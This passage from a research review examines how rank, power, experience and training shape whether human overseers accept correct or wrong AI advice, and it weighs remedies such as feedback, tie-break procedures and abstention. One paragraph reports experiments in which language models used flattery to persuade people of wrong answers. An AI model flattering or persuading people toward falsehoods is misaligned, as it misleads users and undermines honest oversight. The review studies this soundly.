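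The planners reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to equally large errors from a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and feel more disappointed when it fails. The effect on accuracy depends on how far the planners adjusted the forecast. If the AI forecasts sales of 120 and the true figure is 100, lowering the forecast to 90 halves the error, but lowering it to 70 increases it.

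Planners adapted to the system's performance, perhaps partly because, unlike judges and hiring managers, they soon find out how much the company sold and can compare that figure with both the AI's forecast and their own.

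## Surveys, interviews and accident reports

Surveys, interviews and accident reports record people's formal rank or length of service more often than experiments do, but none of them assigns rank at random. A colonel is older than a cadet, has more training and is responsible for more lives, so rank may not be the reason they respond differently to AI. Most of these sources also cover attitudes to AI in general, not whether people accept a particular recommendation. Still, they provide little evidence that people of higher rank dismiss AI regardless of its quality.

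### Senior officers and cadets

The clearest comparison of ranks comes from the American military. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers in October 2023, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random, including the technology's precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust in each technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

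| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Humans and AI share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

On average, the officers trusted the technology more when it was more precise, though one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." In the experiments by Tost and colleagues, participants who had written about having power ignored advice from experts about as often as advice from novices. The officers had real power, yet they did take quality into account. The comparison is loose, because nobody asked the officers to accept or reject any advice.

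Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, although the evidence is weak (p < .10). Lushenko suggests that political approval may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, senior officers may share a concern about blame with the judges who followed an algorithm more closely around elections.

Trust differed between ranks only "to a limited degree" within this group, which Lushenko attributes to a strong shared professional culture. Nearly everyone in the group was also senior, so differences between ranks would have been hard to detect.

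A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers (*Trust but verify*, 2024). The cadets trusted the AI technologies more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission. The article does not give the size of either difference.

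The senior officers were more sceptical than the cadets, but they also seem to have been more selective. If the same attitudes carried over to individual recommendations, we would expect cadets to accept more wrong advice, and perhaps more correct advice as well. The gap may have nothing to do with rank. Lushenko describes it as generational, because the cadets grew up with digital technology. A researcher could begin to separate the two explanations by comparing officers of the same age but different rank, or by surveying the same officers before and after promotion.

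Stated trust also doesn't reliably predict use. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss these generational differences in a US Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko says senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders keep describing AI as decisive for future wars. Such an officer might report low trust in a survey but still approve the AI's recommendations at work. Sparrow adds that people who are used to a technology don't necessarily understand it, which is a reason not to assume the cadets' greater trust is better informed.

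### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how people used advice rather than how they felt about it. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft, learning after each one whether they had been right, and then judged ten more under time pressure. In most rounds they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

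The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, people who know a little about AI trust it too much, and learning more corrects this.

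The curve can't show that the people with the most background were better at using advice, because it counts every change of answer, whether the change was an improvement or a mistake. The recommendations were also right or wrong at random, so on a friend-or-foe question they were about as accurate as a coin toss. Anyone who could do better than chance was right to ignore them, but many participants probably couldn't, since the average score in practice was 2.65 out of 5. The top end of the curve is also uncertain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly.

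As expected, participants who were better at the task were slightly less likely to switch after AI advice. Each extra practice aircraft that someone identified correctly lowered their chance of switching by about 1 percentage point. It is sensible to rely more on one's own judgment after learning that one is good at a task, though the participants could not have known how poor the advice was.

Experience with AI is different from seniority, since a cadet who writes software may have much more of it than a general. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

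| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated rate of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Reported rate of "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much harder to mislead. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Trust in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which is another reason for caution about surveys that measure only trust.

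Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the result, but say they can't prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets may also have been more willing to concentrate on pictures of military aircraft.

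The last row of the table is doubtful evidence for the researchers' conclusion that cadets were as averse to algorithms as everyone else. They define aversion as rejecting correct advice, but their percentages appear to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answers count as averse. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score about 50% for aversion. A score of 44% could therefore come from an excellent overseer or from one who stubbornly rejected correct advice.

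The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to change their minds in general, since they switched only about half as often as the public. Such reluctance does little harm when the advice is no better than chance, but it could do more harm than good with an AI that was right 85% of the time. The cadets did respond to information about the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when the description mentioned extensive testing and training as when it said these were still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public.

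Cadets are near the bottom of the military hierarchy, so the experiment provides evidence about how the army selects and trains future officers, but not about how promotion changes them. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and late-career officers.

### Managers who decide whether a team uses AI

Rank can affect the use of AI advice before any is given, because managers have a say in whether their teams use AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,995 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025, who each supervised at least one employee. Each manager watched one of three randomly assigned videos, about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

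The video about job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. Their staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't planning to protect jobs by hiring more people instead. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers needed no persuading. Before watching, over 70% had a positive view of AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly.

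Managers with more decision authority were keener to adopt AI and argue for it. We would expect the opposite if authority made people hostile to AI, and the result fits with the executives whose share price forecasts got worse after they deferred to ChatGPT. But the researchers randomised only the videos and not the managers' authority, so other differences between companies may explain the result. Companies that give managers more freedom may also buy better AI tools or promote people who like new technology.

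The productivity video did make some managers more willing to argue for AI, namely those with less authority over technology, less support for AI from executives, or teams that seldom used it. Merritt and colleagues favour the explanation that people less familiar with AI had the most to learn from the video, which is simpler than supposing that authority makes people less open to evidence. The video about job losses supports their explanation, because it had largely the same effect across different kinds of managers, including those with authority, even though the information was unwelcome.

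The survey measured intentions just after the videos, and some of the effect may have worn off by the next morning. Still, it suggests that teams can lose correct advice in a way that override rates don't measure. Suppose an AI tool would correct 200 of a team's mistakes in a year and cause 50 new ones. If a manager keeps the tool out, the team makes 150 more mistakes that year than it would have with the tool, even though the manager never overrides a recommendation. The manager's reason may also be unrelated to the tool's accuracy.

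### What professionals say about experience

When people reject advice, interviews can bring out reasons that a rating scale misses. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. The interviewees often put professional experience above AI recommendations, especially when a decision called for judgement about an individual. One interviewee in medicine said that "the best clinicians personalize their decisions around the patient" instead of following the statistics.

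Such a remark is hard to interpret. A doctor who personalises decisions may be using facts that the AI lacks, as the best bail judges seemed to do. But most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and they could probably have explained just as well why individual judgement matters.

Other objections were about the form of the advice. An interviewee from the legal field pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but not a risk score. Interviewees from several fields were more positive about chatbots than about tools that give a single recommendation, because they can ask a chatbot questions. Doctors already consult one another in this way about difficult cases. It is reasonable for people of any rank to want to test advice before relying on it, as these interviewees did.

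Another interviewee brought up reputation, saying it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. The freelancers in Almog's study, who used AI less when an evaluator could see them using it, may have felt something similar.

The interviews can't show whether experience makes people less receptive, because 14 of the 16 interviewees had worked in their fields for at least ten years. Five were mainly researchers, so some of the comments describe how other people behave. The study also covers whether professionals choose to consult an AI, which is a different question from what they do with its answer.

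A smaller set of interviews includes the familiar claim that older staff resist AI. For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland, where the health service did not yet use AI in lung cancer care. A retired nurse imagined that people who had worked on chest X-rays for 40 years would say they didn't trust it. Another nurse expected younger staff to be more accepting than older, more experienced staff, but admitted not knowing what the evidence showed.

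Both nurses were guessing how colleagues would react to a system they had not used, and none of the six clinicians was a radiologist. Some senior people do say such things about themselves, as the senior medical coders did when they complained about their AI. But the experiments with Swedish and Danish doctors gave the nurses' guess little support, and senior people can easily complain about an AI and still follow it when it is right.

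### Accidents with automated systems

People have died in military accidents both because operators rejected correct information from a machine and because they trusted a machine that was wrong. The machines were older tracking and identification systems, not modern AI, but their operators faced much the same choice as an overseer does today.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case in which a crew rejected correct output from the ship's combat system, Aegis, in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The case does not necessarily show an effect of authority. Kahn and colleagues mention the crew's extreme stress but not anyone's rank, and people of any rank might have made the same mistake under that stress.

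The opposite error, accepting incorrect advice, contributed to two accidents in 2003 that involved the Patriot, an American air defence missile, and killed three people. Drawing partly on a 2004 Ministry of Defence report, Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and technical failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The system's tracking and its method of telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles both failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings.

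That practice suggests another way for rank to affect oversight. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with decisions at the top of the organisation, not with the operator's automation bias. A commander who sets such procedures can therefore cause hundreds of junior operators to accept wrong recommendations without ever seeing one.

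Accident reports are a poor guide to how often overriding a machine is a mistake, because investigators don't examine overrides that end well. Suppose senior commanders override an automated warning 200 times and are wrong 10 times, while junior commanders override it 20 times and are also wrong 10 times. If every wrong override causes an accident, there will be reports of ten accidents for each group. Judged only by these reports, the two groups would seem equally reckless, even though the senior commanders were wrong in 5% of their overrides and the junior commanders in 50%.

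## Remedies aimed at the person with authority

An organisation that worries about powerful overseers ignoring correct AI advice could leave their authority intact and try to change how they see their role or their adviser, or give them a better idea of how often their own judgments are right. Researchers seem to have tried the first two remedies only with advice from people. They have tried the third, through feedback and training, with AI advice, but mostly on students and online workers who had no particular authority. These remedies can change how much advice people accept, but there is little evidence that they make people better at telling right advice from wrong.

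Accepting more advice doesn't always improve decisions. The overseer in the earlier example had a hit rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. If a remedy removed this overseer's general reluctance to accept advice but left their discrimination unchanged, the hit rate would rise to 0.66 and the false alarm rate to 0.34. The remedy would produce 27 more correct decisions in every 1,000 if the overseer were right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, but 18 fewer if those accuracies were reversed.

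### Power as a responsibility

People in charge can see their power mainly as an opportunity to do what they think is important or as a responsibility to take care of what needs doing. A chief executive, for example, might see having the final say as a freedom or a duty. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, tested whether people who see their power as a responsibility take more advice.

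| Study | Participants | Source of the difference in views | Adviser | Measure of advice taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisors at work | Supervisors rated their own view of power | Subordinates | Subordinates' ratings |
| 2 | Managers and other powerful professionals | Researchers asked them to think about their position in one way or the other | Experts | Change in answers towards the advice |
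| 3 | People given a powerful role for the experiment | Researchers described the role in one way or the other | A less powerful teammate | Change in answers towards the advice |

In all three studies, people who saw their power as a responsibility took more advice than those who saw it as an opportunity. The first study provides the weakest evidence, because subordinates may describe a conscientious boss as a good listener whether or not the boss changes any decisions. The other two avoid this problem by changing how participants thought about their power and recording their behavior.

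In De Wit and colleagues' studies, a sense of responsibility led participants to take more advice because they thought it was more valuable. The researchers had expected responsibility to work by making people less confident in their own judgement, but neither lower confidence nor a weaker sense of power explained the effect. This is encouraging for employers, who wouldn't need to make overseers doubt themselves. However, the researchers planned to examine perceived value only in the third study, so this explanation depends on a single experiment. And if See and colleagues are right that power makes people overconfident, the remedy would partly make up for the overconfidence without reducing it.

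All three studies measured how far people moved towards advice, which can't show whether they became more selective. The theory behind the studies could support either outcome. De Wit and colleagues suggest that a sense of responsibility makes people more vigilant and deliberate, which should help them spot bad advice. But they also suggest that people who feel responsible welcome advice because it eases the burden of deciding. An overseer who wants that relief might accept whatever the AI recommends, especially if an algorithm's answer is easy to defend afterwards, as it seemed to be for the people who had to report a house price to a lender.

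The remedy would at least be easy to test with AI. The EDPS checklist for institutions includes telling operators that they may override the system, which presents their authority as a freedom. An institution could give half of its operators that message, tell the other half that they must make sure each decision is right, and compare how the two groups respond to correct and incorrect recommendations.

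### Cooperating with the adviser

If powerful people ignore experts because they feel competitive, they should listen more when they expect to cooperate with the expert. Tost and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment, which is also subject to the questions about where that paper's data came from. All 202 participants wrote about having power and then guessed people's weights from photographs. Before they saw any advice, they learned they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser in another task. The adviser was either average or in the top 5% of earlier performers.

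| Later task | Adviser | Advice ignored | Advice adopted outright | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Average | 37.0% | 6.0% | 5.07 |
| Competition | Top 5% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 5.11 |
| Cooperation | Average | 36% | 9.3% | 4.97 |
| Cooperation | Top 5% | 15.1% | 17.6% | 4.08 |

Participants who expected to cooperate gave the top adviser 0.26 more weight than the average one. For those who expected to compete, the difference was only 0.06 and not significant. Unlike in the studies by De Wit and colleagues, lower confidence seemed to matter and statistically accounted for 0.12 of the 0.26 difference.

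With this remedy, participants listened more to the adviser with better credentials and hardly changed how they treated the other, so it did not simply raise acceptance of all advice. But this doesn't establish that they could tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Both advisers gave the same estimates, so the experiment can't show whether cooperative participants would have followed an expert into a mistake.

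The fourth experiment also had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether cooperation helped or competition hurt. Tost and colleagues argue that powerful people normally feel competitive, since powerful participants in their earlier experiments also treated experts and novices alike. But those experiments used students, so they are hard to compare with this one. Nobody in the fourth experiment wrote about lacking power, so we don't know whether people without power would also listen more to an expert partner.

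### Whether an AI can be a partner

Calling an adviser a teammate makes less sense when the adviser is a machine. If overseers don't see a risk score as a rival for status, there is no rivalry for the label to reduce.

Some overseers may see an AI as a rival, particularly if they expect it to replace them. Calling the AI a partner probably wouldn't help them much. Participants in the experiment expected a real joint task, whereas an overseer whose job is at risk would have good reason to doubt the label. A credible promise of job security might help more.

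Working with an AI as a partner doesn't guarantee that people will use its help well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams that each worked with two AIs, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use correct help. The AIs misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the teams had been right at first. Strong teams tended to use the AIs too little and weak teams too much. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct help 64.5% of the time. All the teams were cooperating with the AIs, so the study can't show what difference a cooperative frame makes.

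A cooperative frame also risks making the relationship too warm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people of right and wrong answers. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. In one experiment, the models already persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. A cooperative frame might therefore address a reluctance to accept AI advice that many people don't have, and make them even more likely to accept advice that is wrong.

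### Feedback on past decisions

Feedback is a more natural remedy for overconfidence, because it shows people how often they and their adviser have been right. But feedback can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI. The AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or on none of them. Some students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of (95% confident on average). The students gave up their right answers this often:

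| Form of advice and feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare recommendation, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

These percentages are false alarm rates. Without feedback, students treated a reliable AI and a hopeless one much the same. With feedback, they learned to resist the hopeless one, but were misled far more often when an AI that had always been right made its first mistake. This increase was much smaller when the AI gave only a recommendation, which is closer to what many overseers see. With 39 to 61 students in each group, the difference between 25% and 19% could easily be due to chance.

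Knowing that an AI has a good record doesn't help an overseer identify which of its recommendations is wrong. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback throughout. On the last question, which they had been unsure about, they accepted the AI's advice 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, so they showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong. Students did better on the first question they discussed, which they had answered confidently and before the AI had any record. Across the first two experiments, they accepted 84% of the right advice on that question and 57% of the wrong advice. Knowing something about the subject seems to have helped them judge the advice itself, while feedback about the AI did not.

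The model advising these students was unusual because the researchers had instructed it to be persuasive even when arguing for something false. But *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes a similar drawback to showing users past performance, which probably led them to rely more on an AI even when it was wrong.

Overseers might learn more from feedback that includes the AI's mistakes. People who have experienced an automated aid's failures check its advice more than people who have only heard about them, according to research by Bahner and colleagues cited in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026). More checking could help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice if they learn where the AI tends to fail. Learning only that it fails may make them more suspicious, like the trained participants in Hong Kong who gave an AI's advice less weight after it did worse than they had.

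Some professionals already get training of this kind. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 experienced mammogram readers watched a ten-minute video about an AI tool and then studied 100 cases that showed the tool's decision, whether the patient had cancer and, if so, where. A reader could learn from these cases which cancers the tool tends to miss. Since every reader took the training, the study can't show whether it helped.

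### Training people to know their own accuracy

Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. It fits See and colleagues' explanation for the effect of power, because their powerful participants overestimated how many of their answers were correct. It also seems relevant to AI advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, found that people who overrated their own competence relied too little on an AI and performed much worse as a result. A tutorial made their self-assessments significantly more accurate. It also seemed to make them use the AI's correct advice a little more, but that increase was not significant.

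*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports a more positive result. In one experiment, 117 people predicted strangers' incomes from their profiles, with help from an AI that was 75% accurate and displayed its confidence. About half of them first made 20 practice predictions and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The trained group rejected correct advice less often than the untrained group and did not differ significantly in its use of incorrect advice.

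The apparent improvement in discrimination may only mean that the trained participants became better at predicting incomes. They had practised with feedback, and their first answers were more accurate than the untrained group's. The measure of rejected advice doesn't fully separate better discrimination from better prediction, because someone whose first answer is right already agrees with any correct advice. On a stricter measure, which counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, the trained group was not significantly more accurate.

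Training also made people more likely to side with whoever was more confident. Trained people made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but more when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. An overseer with this training could be especially likely to accept an AI's confident mistakes.

Simpler methods may work about as well. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, 241 people made the predictions without an AI. Those who had to think of reasons they might be wrong and those who received feedback were better calibrated than a control group. Betting imaginary coins on their answers did not significantly improve calibration. People in the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the better-calibrated groups rated theirs, so asking overseers whether they need such training is unlikely to identify the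 ones who do.

### How long the gains last

Nobody knows whether any of these gains would last through a month of real work. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions test a remedy within a single session. The income experiments took about 20 minutes each.

Related research on training has found mixed results. *Verification Learning Theory* reviews attempts to teach people to judge false claims and finds that the gains mostly faded within weeks or months. But simple rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or by a podcast, still helped people a year later. Using an AI for longer isn't a substitute for training. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation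 but did not build a lasting skill at spotting it.

Working with an AI could also undo calibration training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this shift could persist after people stopped working with the AI. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the shift, which suggests that overseers need continuing feedback more than a single course.

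Few organisations can provide this feedback evenly. Durham police could learn only how released suspects behaved, so an officer would hear about cases where HART rated the risk too low but hardly ever about cases where it rated the risk too high. More of this feedback would make the officer warier of recommendations to release people, even if those were the tool's most accurate.

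## Remedies that change the decision procedure

An organisation can also change when its overseers see the AI's advice, how much of it they see, or who settles a disagreement. Some of these procedures lead people to use much more of the correct advice, but often more of the wrong advice too.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to change their mind. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement is final.

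The researchers tested this by recombining answers from ten existing data sets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. For each case, the researchers tried every pair of people who had answered without the AI, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice in the ordinary way. The tie-break was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall.

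| When the first person and the AI disagree | Ordinary advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: its answer prevails (hit rate) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: its answer prevails (false alarm rate) | 20% | 53% |

The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%. In 1,000 cases, the tie-break would therefore use about 78 more correct AI answers and about 43 more wrong ones.

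The tie-break hardly improves people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5 with the tie-break and 0.4 with ordinary advice, while the response criterion (c) falls from about 0.6 to −0.3. The gain comes mostly from accepting the AI's answer more often. On these averages, an organisation would get equally accurate results by adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement, which would take no extra time. The tie-break is worth using only on tasks where people are good enough to beat that policy.

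How good they need to be follows from a formula that Berger and colleagues give for equally skilled people. Write p₁ and p₂ for the accuracy of the first and second person. If everyone's errors are independent,

final accuracy = p₁ p_AI + p₁ (1 − p_AI) p₂ + (1 − p₁) p_AI p₂

The hit rate is p₂, and the false alarm rate is 1 − p₂. The earlier overseer is right 70% of the time. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a second person who is also right 70% of the time brings the final accuracy to 84.7%, about the same as the AI alone. A second person who is right 85% of the time brings it to 90%.

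Real tie-breakers caught fewer of the AI's errors than the formula predicts. They backed the wrong answer in 53% of the disputes where the AI was wrong, compared with 29% where the AI was right, so the same cases were evidently hard for both people and AI systems.

The procedure fails when people are poor at the task. In the data on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With those figures, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 69%, far below that of the AI alone. Ordinary advice with explanations beat the tie-break in three of the seven versions of that experiment.

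The procedure's results also depend on the tie-breaker's skill. In five data sets, Berger and colleagues could rank people by their unaided accuracy. When someone from the top third broke ties, the procedure beat ordinary advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than ordinary advice. The procedure is also a poor choice where wrong AI answers do much more harm than wrong human ones, because it leads to more wrong AI answers being accepted.

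A second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the data set. This averaged roughly seven to nine extra judgements for each additional correct decision. Organisations that already ask several people to vote on each case would save time. In six data sets that the same group analysed, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human choices than a majority vote and was up to 10 points more accurate.

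All of these results come from recombined answers. The people who gave those answers did not know they were settling a dispute, so a real tie-breaker might take more or less care than they did.

### Tie-breakers who can see the AI's answer

British breast screening already works similarly. Two readers examine each mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced the second reader with an AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women and records of any later cancers. The pairs of readers who then arbitrated could see the AI's marks, so their judgements were not independent of it.

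The AI version did about as well as two human readers. It found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. The share of cancers found looks low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Screen readings fell by 46% and arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by about 40%.

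The arbitrators were good at rejecting the AI's mistakes but made much less use of its early warnings. They overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recommendations to recall women who did not have cancer, so they wrongly accepted about 26%. Another 371 women had cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The first reader or the AI had flagged about 124 of these women, but the arbitrators recalled only about 31. Before arbitration, screening with the AI had flagged more than twice as many of these cancers as screening with two human readers, and arbitration removed most of that advantage.

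Many of these rejections were reasonable. The researchers examined 84 cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the mark was right about that spot, even though the woman had cancer. The arbitrators could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse.

Readers may also treat a machine's opinion more critically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them who had done the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

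The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct detections by the AI but, judging by the paper's totals, none by their colleagues. This looks like algorithm aversion, although some suspicion was justified. The AI alone wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the human first readers, and the radiologists had seen a summary of its performance. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a colleague did, despite the radiologists' extra scrutiny of the AI.

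### Advice only some of the time

An AI could also give advice less often, so that people pay more attention when it does. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested this with 455 people who answered eight questions about personal finance. Each question had two good options and several bad ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. For about half of them, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle questions, picked at random. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two questions, and switched to the recommended option this often:

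| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention varied with how skilled participants thought they were (p = .016), but not significantly with their actual accuracy. The drop among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Since feeling powerful seems to raise confidence without raising accuracy, this remedy may best suit people who feel powerful.

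Some of the switches in the table did no good, because the person had already chosen one good option and the AI recommended the other. On questions that self-rated experts first got wrong, the hit rate fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later among those whose AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. Abstention therefore seems to have kept confident people listening rather than made them listen more. These figures come from only 182 answers.

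The experiment could not measure false alarms, because the AI was never wrong. People who think an AI gives advice only when the advice is useful might also accept its mistakes more readily.

The researchers attribute the effect to mental effort, since self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But in their analysis, effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. Irritation is another possible cause, because on two of the middle questions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. A confident person might well stop listening after that. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but the group was too small to rule one out.

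A real system would not abstain at random. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed advisers that learn when a particular expert is likely to benefit. The expert decides first. The adviser then estimates how likely the expert is to be right, how likely the AI is to be right, and how likely the expert is to accept a contradictory recommendation, given how confident both are. It also counts the time that experts spend reconciling a disagreement. In simplified form,

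expected benefit = a (q − p) − k

where a is the chance that the expert accepts the advice, q the chance that the AI is right, p the chance that the expert is right, and k the cost of the expert's time, measured in correct decisions. The adviser withholds its recommendation when the result is negative.

In simulations based on real data, these advisers added more value than conventional ones and did not make experts perform worse. The simulated experts followed patterns from research on human behaviour, but no real experts used the system.

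Under this rule, the overseers who listen least would get the fewest warnings. Suppose an expert and an AI disagree, the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the expert 20%, and reconciling the two takes time worth 0.05 correct decisions. If the expert accepts half of such recommendations, advising is worth 0.25 correct decisions. If the expert accepts one in twenty, advising is worth −0.02, so the adviser saves time by withholding a warning that is probably right. An organisation that cares more about errors than about time can set k, the value placed on that time, to zero, as Wolczynski and colleagues' framework allows. The adviser will then keep warning these overseers.

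### Deciding first, giving reasons and forced reflection

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early experiment with 199 people, in which three such designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

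The timing of AI advice seems particularly important. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support distorted their judgements, especially when they saw it before deciding for themselves.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and describes a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

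These techniques are mainly meant to lower the false alarm rate, and they may do little to raise the hit rate. In most advice-taking experiments, participants already have to give a first answer, and they still reject much of the correct advice. A recorded first answer also makes every later change visible, which led the freelancers in Almog's experiment to accept less of the advice.

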